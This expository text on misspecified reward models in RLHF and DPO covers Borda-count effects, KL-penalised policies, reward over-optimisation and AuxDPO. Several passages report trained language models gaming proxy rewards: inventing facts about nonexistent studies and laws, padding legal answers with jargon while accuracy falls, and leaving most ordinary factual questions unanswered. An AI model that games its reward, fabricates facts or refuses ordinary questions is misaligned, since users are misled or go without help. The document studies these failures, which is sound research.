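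Realizability would require that such scores exist and that the network can represent them. Even the first condition is implausible. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that preferences can be circular when different qualities decide different comparisons. Someone might prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its brevity and C to A for its tone, and no set of scores can reproduce that. The model also assumes that all annotators share one preference mechanism, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that they differ in expertise, attention and values.

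Disagreement among annotators can alone make a reward model rank the wrong response first, even if every annotator is consistent. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to either alternative. But the fitted scores rank responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes in the context of reward learning. If all pairs are equally common, this means ranking responses by the average share of comparisons they win. A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% against A and all of them against C, or 70% on average, so the reward model scores B highest. If nearly all the comparisons were between A and B, it would score A above B. The ranking therefore depends on the mix of data, the same dependence that spoiled the bandit learners' models.

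### Which errors change the policy

A language model trained on the score alone could drift towards whatever strange text the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the language model as it was before this stage. The training maximises

expected R − (1/η) × (Kullback–Leibler divergence of the policy from the reference policy).

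A large η means a weak penalty. The best policy has an exact formula:

π(a | x) = π_ref(a | x) · exp(ηR(x, a)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. With the true rewards in place of R, the formula gives the policy we want. With the reward model's scores, it gives the policy that training aims for.

The example in the table has one prompt with two possible responses, whose true rewards are 1 and 0. The reference policy produces each response half the time, and η = 2. The loss is the shortfall in the penalised objective, measured with the true rewards.

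| Scores for the better and worse response | Largest error | Probability of the better response | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 (the truth) | 0 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 6 and 5 | 5 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Adding 5 to both scores changes nothing, because the extra factor cancels when we divide by Z. This holds even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. Comparisons can't reveal such a constant, since the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between scores. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point about best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

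The last row has a far smaller error than the second but reverses the ranking. Its loss of 0.33 is worse than the 0.22 from skipping this stage of training. The third row ranks the responses correctly, so a greedy learner would lose nothing, but here the size of the gap matters too. Weakening the penalty reduces the loss when the ranking is right and increases it when the ranking is wrong. With η = 20, a model trained on the scores in the third row would give the better response 98% of the time, compared with only 2% for the last row.

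### Regret with a penalty

The regret bound in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, whose error term grows with the square of the uniform error ε, is for this objective. The learner fits rewards by least squares, adds a bonus for uncertainty plus ε itself, and draws its response from the formula above. With high probability, its regret over T rounds is at most of order

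η × (D log(NT) + ε²T),

where N is the number of functions in the class and D is a version of the eluder dimension.

In the two-response example, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 lose 0.0051, while scores of 0.95 and 0.05 lose 0.0012, so halving the error cuts the loss to about a quarter. But a large η can offset the benefit of squaring ε. For ε = 0.05, the error term is 0.005 per round with η = 2, but 0.05 with η = 20, which equals ε. For problems with H steps, the error term grows to ηH³ε² per episode. With H = 20, η = 2 and ε = 0.01, it is 1.6, where the total reward is at most 20.

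The theorem has several limits, most of which the paper lists. The learner needs ε as an input, although the paper suggests running copies with different guesses of ε. The uniform error is measured over every response to every prompt, including gibberish the reference policy would almost never write. The noise in the rewards must be light-tailed, meaning extreme values are very rare. The learner also receives a numerical reward for every response it gives, and the paper leaves learning from comparisons to future work. The result therefore doesn't cover the standard method, which fits a reward model once and then optimises it.

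### Small training error and rare responses

Developers can't measure the uniform error, but they can estimate the average error on responses from the reference policy. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, the formula multiplies the probability of any response by at most e^η, so the mean squared error under the new policy is at most e^η times that under the reference policy. This factor is about 7.4 for η = 2 but 485 million for η = 20, so when η is large, a small error under the reference policy doesn't guarantee low regret.

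*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three outputs, whose true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose the reference policy produces the third output 1% of the time and each of the other two 49.5% of the time. The reward model mixes acceptability with an irrelevant feature that is strongest in the third output, and scores the outputs 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. It ranks the two common outputs in the right order but places the rare, worst output above both.

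| η | Average score | Average true acceptability | Share of the third output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 1% |
| 20 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 3% |
| 200 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 52% |
| 400 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 98% |

The score rises in every row, but the true value first improves and then falls well below where it started. Researchers call this over-optimisation. A developer who checked the reward model on outputs from the reference policy would see the third output only once in a hundred samples.

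A sufficiently strong penalty prevents the damage here, but Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that it may not if scores have no upper limit and their errors are heavy-tailed. For example, suppose the chance that a reference response scores above t is 1/t². A policy that produces a response scoring above 1,000 once in every thousand answers raises its average score by at least about 1, but its divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.006. If it instead produces a score above a million once in a million answers, the gain is at least as large and the divergence falls to 0.000013. The other answers are unchanged, so their true quality doesn't improve. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 1 would require a divergence of at least 0.5.

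Kwa and colleagues also show that weakening the penalty makes the expected true quality of the best policy grow without bound if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit. They tested two open reward models. The scores looked light-tailed on ordinary generated text, and a search for high-scoring token sequences found nothing worth exploiting. Using the best sequence in 1% of answers would raise the average score by about 0.02 at a divergence of 13. This suggests that the two models don't have the heavy-tailed problem, but Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent of quality. In the three-output example the errors do depend on quality, and the penalty can't be too weak even though no score exceeds 0.64.

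### Over-optimisation in experiments

Measuring over-optimisation with human judges would be expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model instead in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The gold model labelled pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and could measure both its proxy score and its gold score at every stage.

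The gold score rose and then fell as the policy diverged from the initial one. The gain in gold score fitted d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the divergence and α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then confirmed it up to 60,000. Proxies did better when they were larger or had more training data, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. An explicit penalty on divergence had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

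Gao and colleagues conclude from the fall in gold score that the proxy's errors either are not normally distributed or are related to the responses that optimisation favours. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent normal noise, optimising it would still raise the gold score by a fixed fraction of the proxy's gain.

Over-optimisation doesn't prove that the model class is wrong, however. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyse a case where it can come from scarce data alone. They assume that the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. A policy whose divergence is at most K can then gain at most σ√(2K), and one that learned from M comparisons can gain at most

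σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)),

where p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If p = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises this ceiling by only 38%. The limit on divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In their experiments with a gold model, the best gold score did grow about this slowly, although log M fitted nearly as well as its square root.

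A gold model also removes some of the misspecification that real annotators would cause. Its labels all come from one set of scores, so they contain no cyclic preferences and no disagreement between annotators. These experiments may therefore understate how serious the problem is when the data come from humans.

More recent work has found curves of different shapes. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from two families against proxies from the same families, and measured quality by the average score of two gold models. By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score was not matched by a gain in gold score, but the gold score levelled off instead of collapsing. Wang and colleagues attribute this levelling off to the penalty. In an exploratory run with a weaker penalty, the gold score fell slightly more after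 its peak.

*Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, reports that the true score, accuracy on 84 test questions, fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of training, while the proxy reward rose. After training, on a larger set of 320 questions, 141 answers had gone from right to wrong and only four from wrong to right. The answers had become longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

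Methods that train without a separate reward model over-optimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods' results. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which optimising an imperfect proxy can make true reward rise and then fall, improve throughout, decline at once, or decline and then recover, depending on the conditions.

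### Accurate reward models that teach badly

The two proxies in Wang and colleagues' experiment each ranked about 80% of held-out pairs correctly, but language models trained on them behaved very differently. One proxy gave higher scores to confident details, and models trained on it invented facts about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of tests, compared with 83% and 95% before this training. The other gave higher scores to answers that appeared diligent. Models trained on it invented far less, but the two model families left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up. Wang and colleagues found that neither proxy rewarded correctness as such.

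Reward models are usually compared by accuracy, the share of pairs they rank correctly, which ignores the size of the score differences. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that small differences slow training, however accurate the ranking. As the variance of the scores shrinks, the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. Dividing every score difference by 10 divides the variance by 100, which makes this lower bound on training time about 4.6 times as large.

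Razin and colleagues tested this by compressing the scores of a gold model without changing its ranking. The compressed model was perfectly accurate, but over the training runs it raised the true reward more slowly than proxies that correctly ranked only about 60% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own responses. Across six reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the scores and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own responses. The sample is small, and it includes the compressed model, which was designed to be accurate but train slowly. Accuracy also matters more in longer runs, because they found that true reward levels off sooner with an inaccurate proxy and may then fall. For best-of-n sampling, they prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

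Some ranking errors can speed up learning. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) study cases where a mediocre response is much more common than the best one. In the simplest version of their model, training favours a response at a rate equal to its probability multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the current average.

Suppose the best response has reward 1 and probability 1%, a mediocre one has reward 0.8 and probability 30%, and the rest have reward −1. The average reward is −0.44, so the rate is 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 for the best response and 0.3 × 1.24 = 0.37 for the mediocre one. Training first concentrates on the mediocre response and can stay there for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response −1, the rates become 0.020 and −0.006, and training moves straight towards the best response. The error only makes training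 faster, since the true rewards also lead to the best response eventually.

Other errors are harmless because the language model almost never produces the response, or because the wrong score is still below the current average. Shang and colleagues adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore errors of the second kind. They compared it with the standard measure by training four language models with 13 reward models each. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better, but no version reached a rank correlation of 0.4 with that gain, and some correlations were negative.

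Other comparisons also found that a high benchmark score does not guarantee good results in reinforcement learning. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same language model with two reward models that had similar benchmark scores. One run kept improving, while the other collapsed even though its reward rose steadily. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that some reward models with high benchmark scores worked well for best-of-n sampling but lagged in reinforcement learning when they were built from a different language model than the one being trained, or had been trained on different prompts from those used in reinforcement learning. A benchmark measures errors on a fixed set of responses, but the responses a reward model scores during reinforcement learning change as the language model changes.

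### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. Rearranging the formula for the best policy gives

R(x, a) = (1/η) log(π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x)) + a constant for each prompt.

The constant cancels in comparisons, so developers can substitute this expression into the Bradley–Terry model and fit the policy to the comparisons directly. The derivation assumes the policy can take any form. A real language model has far fewer parameters than there are prompt-response pairs, so it can express only some reward functions in this way. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO then finds the closest reward function the model can express, with each pair of responses weighted by how often annotators compared it.

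Their example has three responses with true rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, so it produces each response a third of the time and its average reward is 2. The table shows what DPO learns with η = 0.1 and unlimited comparisons.

| Pairs that annotators compare | θ | Probability of the best response | Average true reward |
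|---|---|---|---|
| First and third only | 0.10 | 30.1% | 1.97 |
| All pairs equally | −0.04 | 34.8% | 2.01 |
| First and second only | −0.05 | 35.0% | 2.02 |
| Second and third only | −0.20 | 40.2% | 2.07 |

In the first row, DPO correctly learns that the first response beats the third. But the policy can raise the probability of the first response only by lowering that of the second, which is the best. The average reward falls below that of the reference policy, even though every comparison follows the Bradley–Terry model and data are plentiful. This problem would fail Banerjee and Gopalan's test for the robust observation region, because different comparisons lead to opposite rankings.

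Two-step training with an accurate reward model would choose a θ of about −0.05, whichever pairs were used to fit the reward model. But this comparison favours the two-step method because it assumes that only the policy class is too small. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) proves that the performance gap between the two methods depends on what is misspecified.

Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix called AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the implied reward of each response in the data. These numbers can account for the part of the true reward that the policy can't express, but a constraint stops them from changing the direction two-step training would move the policy. In the example, they can raise or lower the rewards of the first two responses together, or of the third alone, but can't change the gap between the first two. If all three pairs appear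 in the data, even if some appear much more often than others, the fit gives a θ of about −0.05.

They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a general preference dataset and tested it on multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Accuracy was 25% before training, 27% after DPO and 39% after AuxDPO. When the training data came from the same set of questions as the test, accuracy was 47% after DPO and 52% after AuxDPO.
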